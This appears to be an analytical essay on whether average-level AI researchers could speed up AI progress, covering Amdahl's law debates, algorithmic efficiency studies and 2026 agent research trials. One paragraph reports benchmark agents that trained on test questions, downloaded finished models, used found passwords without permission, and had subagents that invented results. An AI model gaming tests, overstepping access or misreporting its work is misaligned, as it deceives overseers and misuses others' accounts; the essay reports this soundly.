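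To become a superhuman researcher, the coder then has to acquire any skills it still lacks. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that it already has the skills it needs, or nearly does. They give a 25 per cent chance that it needs new training tasks that use no more compute than before, which would take people about two years to build. They give a 30 per cent chance that the training would also need much more compute, and another 30 per cent chance that the gap is a scientific problem that needs new methods. Either would take about five years.

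At five times the usual pace, four years of human work takes about ten months. But the pace rises towards 25 times as the AI improves, so the median time in the simulation is about four months.

This calculation applies the speed-up to all the remaining work, including work that needs the skills the AI lacks. If the AI lacks scientific judgement and giving it that skill takes a new idea, fast coders may speed up the work by much less than fivefold. A problem that would have taken five years could then still take several.

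### The dispute over Amdahl's law

A critic on LessWrong argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such large speed-ups require AI to accelerate almost every detail of research. Besides running experiments, companies have to collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety. Some of this may need experts from other fields. In the comments, the critic imagined 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 per cent of the work. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them, somewhat better at 40 and no better at the other 10, those 10 still make up at least 1 per cent of the original work, so the overall speed-up can be at most a hundredfold.

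Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection. Suppose writing and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. If AI chooses experiments that are four times as valuable, progress can still be about four times as fast. The critic replied that AI research has too many different parts for better choices of experiments to make up for every slow part. The critic also argued that AI would probably learn to choose experiments later than it learned to run them.

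An average AI can't benefit from Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer anyway, because it chooses experiments no better than the people it works with.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to the critic in the comments that a superhuman researcher, by definition, can do the best human researcher's entire job, including any task that would otherwise hold it back. If it is only as good as people at the ten difficult activities but does them 30 times as fast, the limit in the critic's example rises from 100 to 3,000. He said compute could still hold research back, even though the AI would have all the skills it needs.

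The critic accepted this and acknowledged in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, that they had misunderstood what the milestone meant. They still had trouble believing the largest speed-ups, but allowed that their intuition might be wrong. The main remaining dispute was how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to an AI with no important gaps. The critic thought an estimate of 1.5 to 10 years of human work was too low.

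One of the AI 2027 forecasters argued that the gap could be smaller, because an AI that can handle coding projects lasting months might already have most of the skills of a researcher. Companies can train AI on short coding tasks because a computer can check the results quickly. Months-long projects, like research, have vaguer goals and few intermediate results to check.

The forecasters have since moved closer to the critic's view. Their revised model (AI Futures, 2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous one did, in large part because they now expect smaller speed-ups before AI automates all the research.

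Greenblatt's reply would also apply to an AI that was average at every task. If it did them all 30 times as fast as people, Amdahl's law would allow a 30-fold speed-up. An AI that did 90 per cent of the work a hundred times as fast, but left the rest to people, would speed up research only about ninefold. So an AI with no outstanding skills could speed up research more than one that was brilliant at most tasks but had a few serious gaps. Existing AI systems are closer to the second kind.

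Collecting data from people may be one part of research that AI cannot do. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI can instead learn from its own attempts, because a computer can check them.

### Fast, nearly free junior workers

Greenblatt thinks AI could speed up research a lot even if it can't do every part of it. He imagines junior hires who cost almost nothing, work ten times as fast as people and never stop. They would write code, check each experiment before launch, monitor and debug it, and summarise the results. He thinks this could plausibly make AI research ten times as fast.

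An experienced software developer objected that managing junior staff takes time, because someone has to assign their tasks and check their work. The developer had sometimes found it quicker to do the work alone, and doubted that any team they had led, even one with many senior members, was more than five times as productive as they were by themselves. A senior researcher who supervised all day might also lose the hands-on experience that good judgement depends on.

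Greenblatt replied that people would put up with more trouble from assistants this fast. With so many of them, a company could also demand much more checking before a person saw any results. The company would have to teach only one assistant, because it could then make as many copies as it needed. An assistant that worked ten times as fast would gain at least ten months' experience in a month.

Amdahl's law gives an estimate of how much the remaining human work limits the speedup. Suppose a senior researcher works 40 hours a week and spends eight of them on decisions that the junior workers can't make. If the junior workers did everything else instantly, the researcher would get five times as much done. If giving instructions and checking results added four hours to what used to be a week's work, the gain would fall to 3.3 times. For a tenfold gain, decisions and supervision together could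 take only four of the original 40 hours.

Each week of progress seems more likely to need several hours of human decisions, so if the company keeps doing the same kind of research, a three- to fivefold gain is more plausible than a tenfold one. Average researchers would need less supervision than junior ones, but their mistakes might be harder to spot.

### Moving effort to where AI helps most

A company can change the kind of research it does. *The Novelty Bottleneck* compares Amdahl's law, which concerns finishing a fixed job sooner, with Gustafson's law, under which extra processors let people take on more routine work in the same time. Greenblatt similarly argues that a company may not need to automate 90 per cent of its researchers' current work to do AI research ten times as fast, because it can shift its effort to the work that AI does best.

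Greenblatt imagines two equally useful lines of research that each take half of a company's effort. AI makes one of them 30 times as fast and can't help with the other. If the company needs results from both in equal amounts, research overall becomes only 1.9 times as fast. But if progress in one can replace progress in the other, total progress is 15.5 times as fast before anyone switches lines. Moving everyone to the faster line could bring it closer to 30 times. He claims only that the gain could exceed tenfold, depending on how quickly returns diminish.

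Returns could diminish very quickly. If total progress were 20 times as fast and all of it came from one line of research, the company would make 40 years of that line's normal progress in one year. The easy ideas might run out within months. Greenblatt expects specialisation to make only about a twofold difference in practice.

His argument amounts to saying that σ is high. Tadepalli notes that if σ is 1 or more, the capability condition holds automatically, because AI can make up for the work it can't do by doing enough of the work it can. This is more plausible for separate lines of research than for the steps within one. A company can make models cheaper to run instead of looking for a new training method, but better code won't make up for a worthless research question.

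Specialisation helps most when average AI researchers can do a whole line of work, from question to result. Making code run faster is a good candidate, but the AI may gain little of the judgement it lacks by doing it.

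## Are many small improvements enough, or does transformative AI need rare ideas?

AIs that are average at research would probably be good at making code run faster, cleaning data and tuning training runs. If enough of these small improvements add up to transformative AI, a large number of these AIs could build it. But if transformative AI requires a few ideas that only exceptional people have, these AIs could make existing methods very efficient and still never build it.

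### How much the Transformer contributed

An earlier study estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which methods were responsible. They trained small language models with and without particular techniques and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

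Most techniques saved less than half the compute. At the smallest scale, all the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7 times. Small improvements often overlap, so many of them combined can help much less than their individual results suggest.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. A modern Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparison, 29 times in a larger one, and an estimated 77 times at 2017 compute budgets. The table shows their estimate for 2023 budgets. The last column counts every doubling of efficiency equally.

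| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72 per cent |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16 per cent |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12 per cent |
| Total | 3,360× | 100 per cent |

The second change corrected a mistake. In 2020, an influential set of formulas led companies to make their models too large for the amount of data they used. The formulas were wrong for fairly ordinary reasons, such as relying on very small models and not counting some of their parameters. Average researchers who were careful and had enough compute might have found these errors.

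They would have been less likely to come up with the Transformer. Even if one of them had, small tests would have shown a useful improvement but little sign that it would eventually reach several hundredfold.

However, working faster can temporarily make up for missing a rare idea. By these estimates, everything except the Transformer accounts for 28 per cent of past progress. Researchers who could find everything else, but never the Transformer, would have had to work about 3.6 times as fast to match the field's overall pace. If they had also failed to notice the mistake about model size, they would have had to work more than 8 times as fast. Either speed-up would work only while enough ordinary improvements remained to be found.

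Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to get these estimates, because the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters. They also had to guess how well LSTMs would have done with years of further tuning. The top two changes still made up most of the gain when they varied the scaling difference between the two designs by 25 per cent. But their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier figure of 22,000. They didn't test better training data, which may explain part of the gap.

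Their results also suggest that some "algorithmic progress" involves no new discovery. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 because companies used more compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if compute stopped growing, which would halve *r*. Chan and colleagues' estimate would fall from 1.39 to about 0.7, too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's lower estimate of 1.2 already includes a reduction for this.

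### Evidence that small improvements add up

Other fields have progressed more smoothly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In many of these areas, better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware did. Improvements tended to be small, and progress was fairly smooth over the years. Grace warned that the figures were probably optimistic, since people are more likely to measure problems on which progress is fast.

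The clearest record of small gains in AI comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in the shortest time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. This 32-fold speedup took 77 records, so the average record shortened training by only about 4 per cent.

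A few records came from original research. The best known is Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which cut the time by 21 per cent. If each doubling of speed counts equally, Muon accounts for about 7 per cent of the total gain, compared with about 21 per cent for two records that brought in existing techniques from other projects. Other records, such as one that lowered a setting from 30 to 15, needed hardly any insight.

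This is good news for average researchers, but the contest favours the kind of work they do best. It started from a Transformer, and each attempt takes minutes and gives a clear score. The contest also measures only how much an idea helps a small model. Muon is now used to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so its share of the contest's gains may understate its importance.

Much of the progress since the Transformer may have come from better data. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* combined seven published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public datasets from the same years, and tested the resulting models on fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest data to the newest made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The datasets improved largely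 because people collected more web pages and got better at filtering them.

These results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, since even the oldest recipe used a Transformer. One rare idea may have come first, followed by years of gains from data and small changes. But these experiments were also small, and filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from more text even if some of it is poor. Most of the datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much anyone can improve the selection.

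### Is improving data ordinary work?

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, also thinks data is the basis of algorithmic progress, but he doubts that AI can easily improve the data. Researchers spend much of their time looking through data, developing intuitions and starting large training runs on a hunch. When Lambert and his colleagues developed the Tülu 3 training recipe, they found that a small dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have made by steadily raising a score.

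He expects AI systems to be good at fast trial and error on narrow measures, such as a benchmark score, which would improve models a little at a time. He doesn't think this would produce the kind of idea that led OpenAI to train GPT-3, or to build its first reasoning model by using far more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that earn a reward. In a later Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is making research much easier but still doesn't expect a sudden takeoff.

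Lambert's example also shows how a large workforce could make up for limited insight when a discovery depends on luck. AI copies that routinely tested every new dataset on mathematics would have found the benefit of the instruction data without having to predict it. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar point in the Dwarkesh Podcast discussion, where he says that automated researchers seemingly could have found many past data improvements by training models on different versions of the data and comparing the results.

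This seems right for filtering and mixing data, as long as the company has enough chips for the tests. It is less convincing for decisions like whether to train GPT-3, which a company can't test cheaply beforehand. An average workforce could improve the data for an existing type of model but might not know which new type was worth building.

### Research as apple picking

Cunningham and Shetty, both of METR, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI can pick the low apples quickly and cheaply, including some that people have missed, but it can't reach the high ones. People are slower but can reach them all. With *h* for the share of apples within the AI's reach, the share left on the tree is:

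apples left = h × e^−(P + A) + (1 − h) × e^−P

P is the amount of searching people have done and A is the amount the AI has done, each adjusted for how quickly that searcher finds apples. More AI searching shrinks only the first term, so AI searching alone can never clear the top of the tree.

Suppose a field has 1,000 possible improvements and average AI researchers can find 600 of them. People alone would find about 10 per cent of the remaining improvements each year. The AI workforce searches 20 times as fast, but only among those 600. The table shows how many improvements are found after different periods.

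| Time | People alone | AI workforce alone | AI workforce ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25 | 236 | 596 |
| 1 year | 95 | 519 | 600 |
| 5 years | 393 | 600 | 600 |
| 10 years | 632 | 600 | 600 |

In its first year, the AI workforce finds as much as people would in more than seven years, and then it almost stops. A workforce ten times as large stalls within the first few months. People working alone overtake the AI workforce after about nine years.

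A company would therefore use AI until the easy improvements ran low and then rely more on people. Cunningham and Shetty expect this pattern to repeat with each new generation of AI, though frequent releases may make overall progress look smooth. They estimated that in March 2026, AI agents could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. Running the agents a second time would not have added as much.

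The stall isn't permanent if the improvements let the next AI find harder ones. Suppose every three improvements bring one more within the next generation's reach. The first generation finds 600, the next finds 200 and the one after that about 67, so the total levels off at 900. If every 100 improvements instead brought another 120 within reach, each generation would find more than the last until none were left. Cunningham and Shetty express the same condition using METR's time horizon, saying that progress sustains itself if each doubling of the horizon leads to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon.

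Cheaper copies of the AI would stall sooner and couldn't find harder improvements. Training a more capable successor could help with that, but Cunningham and Shetty suspect that the main training of a language model offers relatively few easy improvements, because tests are slow and expensive. They expect AI to do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, where it can test ideas cheaply.

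An AI that is average at today's research might also become below average if it discovered a replacement for the Transformer. Forethought points out that today's models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. No such material would exist for a new design. The AI could write its own, but that would take time and compute, and models often learn less from such material than from what people write.

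Cunningham and Shetty call the version with a growing AI a proof of concept, and it leaves out how one discovery leads to others. Many of the small changes Gundlach and colleagues tested are improvements to the Transformer, so they became useful only after somebody had invented it. A few excellent people could supply major new ideas like that to an average AI workforce, and the copies could quickly work out the details. Progress would then be much faster than today but would still depend on how often those people had such ideas.

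### Does better AI research lead to transformative AI?

AI that was improving quickly at AI research might not improve as quickly at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. Suppose the first doubling of training efficiency makes AI one point better at running a factory, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would never exceed two points, however fast the doublings came.

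Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) makes the most detailed case that this will happen. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise. He thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get ever higher benchmark scores without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

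A model can learn programming from online text because that text includes the work itself, whereas the text about most other jobs only describes the work. Reed compares learning those jobs from text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says that Claude can write well about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Companies can't solve this by getting models to learn more from each example if there are no examples.

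He also doubts that simulations could supply the missing practice. Automated graders accept many programs that the software's maintainers would reject, almost half in one comparison Reed cites. It would be even harder to tell whether the AI was really improving in a field it doesn't yet understand. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, doesn't exist until someone acts. Reed therefore expects AI to become generally capable only through slow, expensive use in the real economy.

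Current AI training methods give this argument some support. Companies build practice tasks for individual skills, such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. At one supplier Reed describes, an engineer spends a week creating a task to correct a single weakness. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies wouldn't need to do this if they were close to an AI that could learn as people do. Lambert adds that laboratories buy training data that closely resembles popular benchmarks, so rapidly rising scores don't necessarily mean that AI is getting better at everything.

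AI can get plenty of practice in programming and mathematics because its answers can be checked automatically, but a company can't quickly and reliably score how well it manages staff or designs a drone that works in battle. Lambert expects progress in such areas to be more like progress in robotics, where conditions keep changing and improvement has been slow.

### Could a better way of learning solve the data problem?

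Forethought replies that AI researchers could first develop a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, so automating the whole economy wouldn't depend on today's learning methods. Learning methods often work in very different fields, even though a trained model may be bad at tasks it has never seen. The Transformer began as a way to process text and now also works for images and sound. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, used one method to learn both chess and Go.

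The new AI would then need much less real-world data. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience. Many companies would refuse because their data often gives them an advantage over competitors, but Forethought expects them to agree if the resulting AI works only for them. It guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

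Reed answers that AI researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought proposes developing methods on programming and mathematics, then testing them on very different digital tasks such as online games, accounting software and awkward government computer systems. This seems a reasonable test for office work, but less so for jobs that depend on physical skill or on how other people react.

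Inventing the method is the more serious difficulty for an AI that is only average at research. Forethought assumes that AI will already be far better than people at AI research when it does this. An average AI workforce could run the tests Forethought describes, but making AI learn as efficiently as a person may require an idea as rare as the Transformer. Forethought says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. It also suggests other approaches, such as making models learn better from what they are currently reading, and small improvements might be enough for some of these.

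If the average workforce didn't find such a method, it would have to collect data one field at a time, in the way Reed describes. Reed accepts that an AI company could pay workers to wear cameras and sensors, but thinks this would be slow and very expensive. He still expects superintelligence eventually. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they say a narrow system might happen to discover a much better way of learning.

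### How much a temporary speed-up could matter

An AI that is only average at research could bring transformative AI much closer even if the speed-up it caused didn't sustain itself. Suppose transformative AI is ten years away at today's pace. If all progress became five times as fast, it would take two years. The table shows how long it would take if the speed-up were more limited.

| Effect of AI researchers | Time to transformative AI |
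|---|---|
| No speed-up | 10 years |
| All progress is five times as fast | 2 years |
| Only software progress is five times as fast | 3.3 years |
| Progress is five times as fast until the six years' worth within their reach runs out | 5.2 years |
| Progress is five times as fast for one year | 6 years |

The third row uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software accounts for half of AI progress, with compute continuing to grow at its usual rate. The fourth row is the apple-picking case, in which the copies do six years' worth of work in 1.2 years and people do the other four years' worth at today's pace.

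All these figures assume that today's kind of progress would reach transformative AI in ten years. If transformative AI instead needed an idea that people might not find for thirty years and that average AI researchers could never find, doing everything else five times as fast would hardly change when it arrives.

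## What have AI researchers achieved so far?

No AI system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 review by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues for the research institute RAND. They also found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research and development, but is much better at some of those parts than at others.

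### Open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can take a whole project from question to result. AI agents tried to answer one research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

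One question, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it learned from. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), web access, GPU credit and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could also delegate work to subagents and ask several AI tools to review its drafts.

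The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and dense writing.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good, and both reviewers said these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

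The agents did badly once those ideas ran into problems. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected all six approaches it tried within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They rarely handed the question to a new subagent that hadn't seen the failed attempts. Forced restarts improved results in the team experiments described earlier, so a company might be able to correct some of this behavior with better software.

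More time or money would probably not have saved these papers, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the agent used its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money on testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

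The reasons for the rejection show that the agents are below an average professional, though rejection alone would not, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions. A competent researcher who read fifteen bad reviews with days to spare would usually change the plan.

The evidence is still thin. The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The original researchers had spent months on their projects and used far more GPU time. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they disclose as a possible source of bias. They couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Earlier trial runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off were clearly worse, so better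 models may do better.

Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at AI companies depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of that work consists of raising a score that somebody has already defined, the agents' failures matter less.

### Problems with a score

AI agents have matched or beaten people on some problems where a computer can score every attempt. Anthropic gave a group of agents an unsolved AI safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem in over 800 hours of combined work.

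Two people working for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents spent about ten times as long. The result shows that AI agents can achieve more than experts by working many more hours, which is what the argument for average researchers depends on. It doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work achieves as much as an hour of a researcher's. People had also chosen the problem, and the agents could measure each attempt by how well the stronger model performed after training.

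In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment on correcting safety failures, the AI agents' best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers. This experiment also relied on automatic scores. The agents mitigated ten failures, and the company compared their work with that of 28 people on seven of them.

These problems suited the agents unusually well. A more routine task is post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank and colleagues, gives an agent ten hours on one H100 chip to improve a small raw model's score on a target test. In March 2026 the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions released by the models' developers.

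Later agents have done better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports November results for one raw model, Qwen3-4B. The table compares the results of two of the agents with those of the developer's official version of the model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Open-ended user requests (ArenaHard) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
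| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

The raw model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79 per cent of the gap to the official version and Opus 4.8 closed 65 per cent. The March averages covered several raw models, so they aren't directly comparable with these figures.

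The official version is a demanding standard because its developers can use far more computing power than one chip provides in ten hours. But it has to do well on many tasks at once, while each agent trains for one test at a time. It would be fairer to compare the agents with a median researcher who had the same chip and ten hours.

PostTrainBench agents have also cheated. Some trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or found passwords for paid AI services and used them without permission. Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their own experiments and found no significant cases, although subagents invented or misreported results five times, all of which the main agent caught. Agents can also give up too soon. According to a PostTrainBench leaderboard note cited by Kirgis and colleagues, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each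 time it stopped before its time ran out.

Much of the recent progress has come from the software around the model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving agents more structure. One keeps a shared record of which changes to the data helped, and another separates planning, data preparation, training and testing into explicit steps. Improvements like these don't require a new frontier model, so average AI researchers might be able to make them. However, when Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve their agent software, it made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main problems.

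Agents that try to improve a model over several rounds have made only small gains so far. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, an agent that tested different training techniques on a model with 30 billion parameters and used the results to plan its next experiments. After four rounds, the model's scores had risen modestly. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, says that self-improving programs have existed for decades, but that doing the research needed to build a better successor is much harder.

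AI can also do some things that human researchers can hardly do at all. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators claimed that GPT-6 Astra had fixed a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights directly, which raised its score on a mathematics test sixfold. The repaired models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. An Oxford researcher quoted there thinks Astra probably learned the skill from earlier experiments by people.

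### Where AI is average

The table gives a rough judgement of how current AI systems compare with the median professional at each part of research.

| Part of research | Compared with the median professional | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | Above | Agents did nearly all the engineering in two research projects without help |
| Planning experiments towards a fixed score | Above | Opus 5.5 used chips more efficiently than the best human attempts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests |
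| Finding relevant literature | About average | Reviewers were impressed, but the agents' papers cited a third to a half as many works as the originals |
| Having first ideas | About average | The agents' ideas resembled the original authors' early ones |
| Post-training a model | Uncertain | Agents beat official versions on some tests but lost on average, with much less time |
| Designing a study that convinces experts | Below | Agents relied on small or artificial datasets |
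| Abandoning a failing approach | Below | Neither agent started again after repeated rejections |
| Explaining results | Below | Reviewers struggled to tell what the agents had found |
| Choosing what to research | No good test | People still make these decisions |

The two judgements about experiments concern different skills, so they don't necessarily conflict. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests came with a fixed problem and a score, whereas in the NeurIPS projects the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

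No current system clearly qualifies as "average" in the sense used here, which concerns overall output. The first ideas and the code were good enough, but neither NeurIPS project produced the kind of result expected of a median professional. The same systems may already be well above average on well-scored problems, though.

### Inside the companies

AI companies know more about their own systems than outsiders do, and what they publish suggests that AI's share of research work is rising quickly. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, "led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic also reports having about 30,000 agents at work, roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate of how many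 people the frontier companies employed in 2025.

The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may exaggerate how fast Claude improved. A task counts only when Claude can do most of it, so long, gradual progress could cause many tasks to start counting within the same few months. Anthropic also notes, in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that it used its own models to rate the tasks.

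Even if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But Claude also helps with much of the rest. AI plays a substantial part in over 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work, according to Inc. Russia's report on a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister on 30 November.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". According to Mint, the company means a system that works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A manager would not expect to intervene that often in a median professional's half-day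 tasks, so "intern" seems a fair description.

According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, each OpenAI researcher also now manages almost six eight-hour workdays of agent work a day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. If an agent's workday were as useful as a researcher's, the company would have nearly seven times the research effort its staff could supply alone. With a λ of 0.4, that would make research about 2.2 times as fast as without agents. The true gain is probably smaller, because some agent work is wasted and people have to check the rest.

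At the prices OpenAI charges customers, using the agents in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. There were nearly six agent workdays for each researcher workday, so an agent's workday would have cost about a third as much as a person's. OpenAI's own costs should be lower, since customer prices normally include a profit margin. But adding many more agents would still be a noticeable expense for a company using them this heavily, especially if they took up chips that could otherwise serve customers.

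The most important claims are often the hardest to check. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the system card, the 81-page document describing the models' abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

The companies reported all these figures themselves and define them differently. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much research AI has automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much models improve because of AI's ideas. That last figure would be the best evidence of whether AI can do more than engineering. AISI's *Technical primer* says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

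### Has AI progress sped up?

Anthropic has published, or allowed others to publish, several measures of how much AI is helping it. They give very different answers.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Average productivity gain that staff reported in informal polls, October 2026 | About 12× |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | About 8× |
| Typical gain in output reported in a survey of 130 staff | About 4× |
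| Pace of improvement in its models' benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9× |

Code can increase much faster than useful results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies a much smaller speed-up in research, though he says some of his colleagues disagree. If half of the work is something other than coding, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, by Amdahl's law. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people are also writing a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

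Staff estimates are unreliable for a different reason. In METR's early-2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). In METR's later survey, its own staff, who know about this result, gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group.

Controlled trials have become harder to run because developers expect so much from AI. METR (2026) said in February that its newer productivity trial was missing tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, so the trial probably understated the benefit. Self-reports, by contrast, are likely to overstate it.

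Benchmark scores avoid this problem because they measure the models that the research produces. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

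METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

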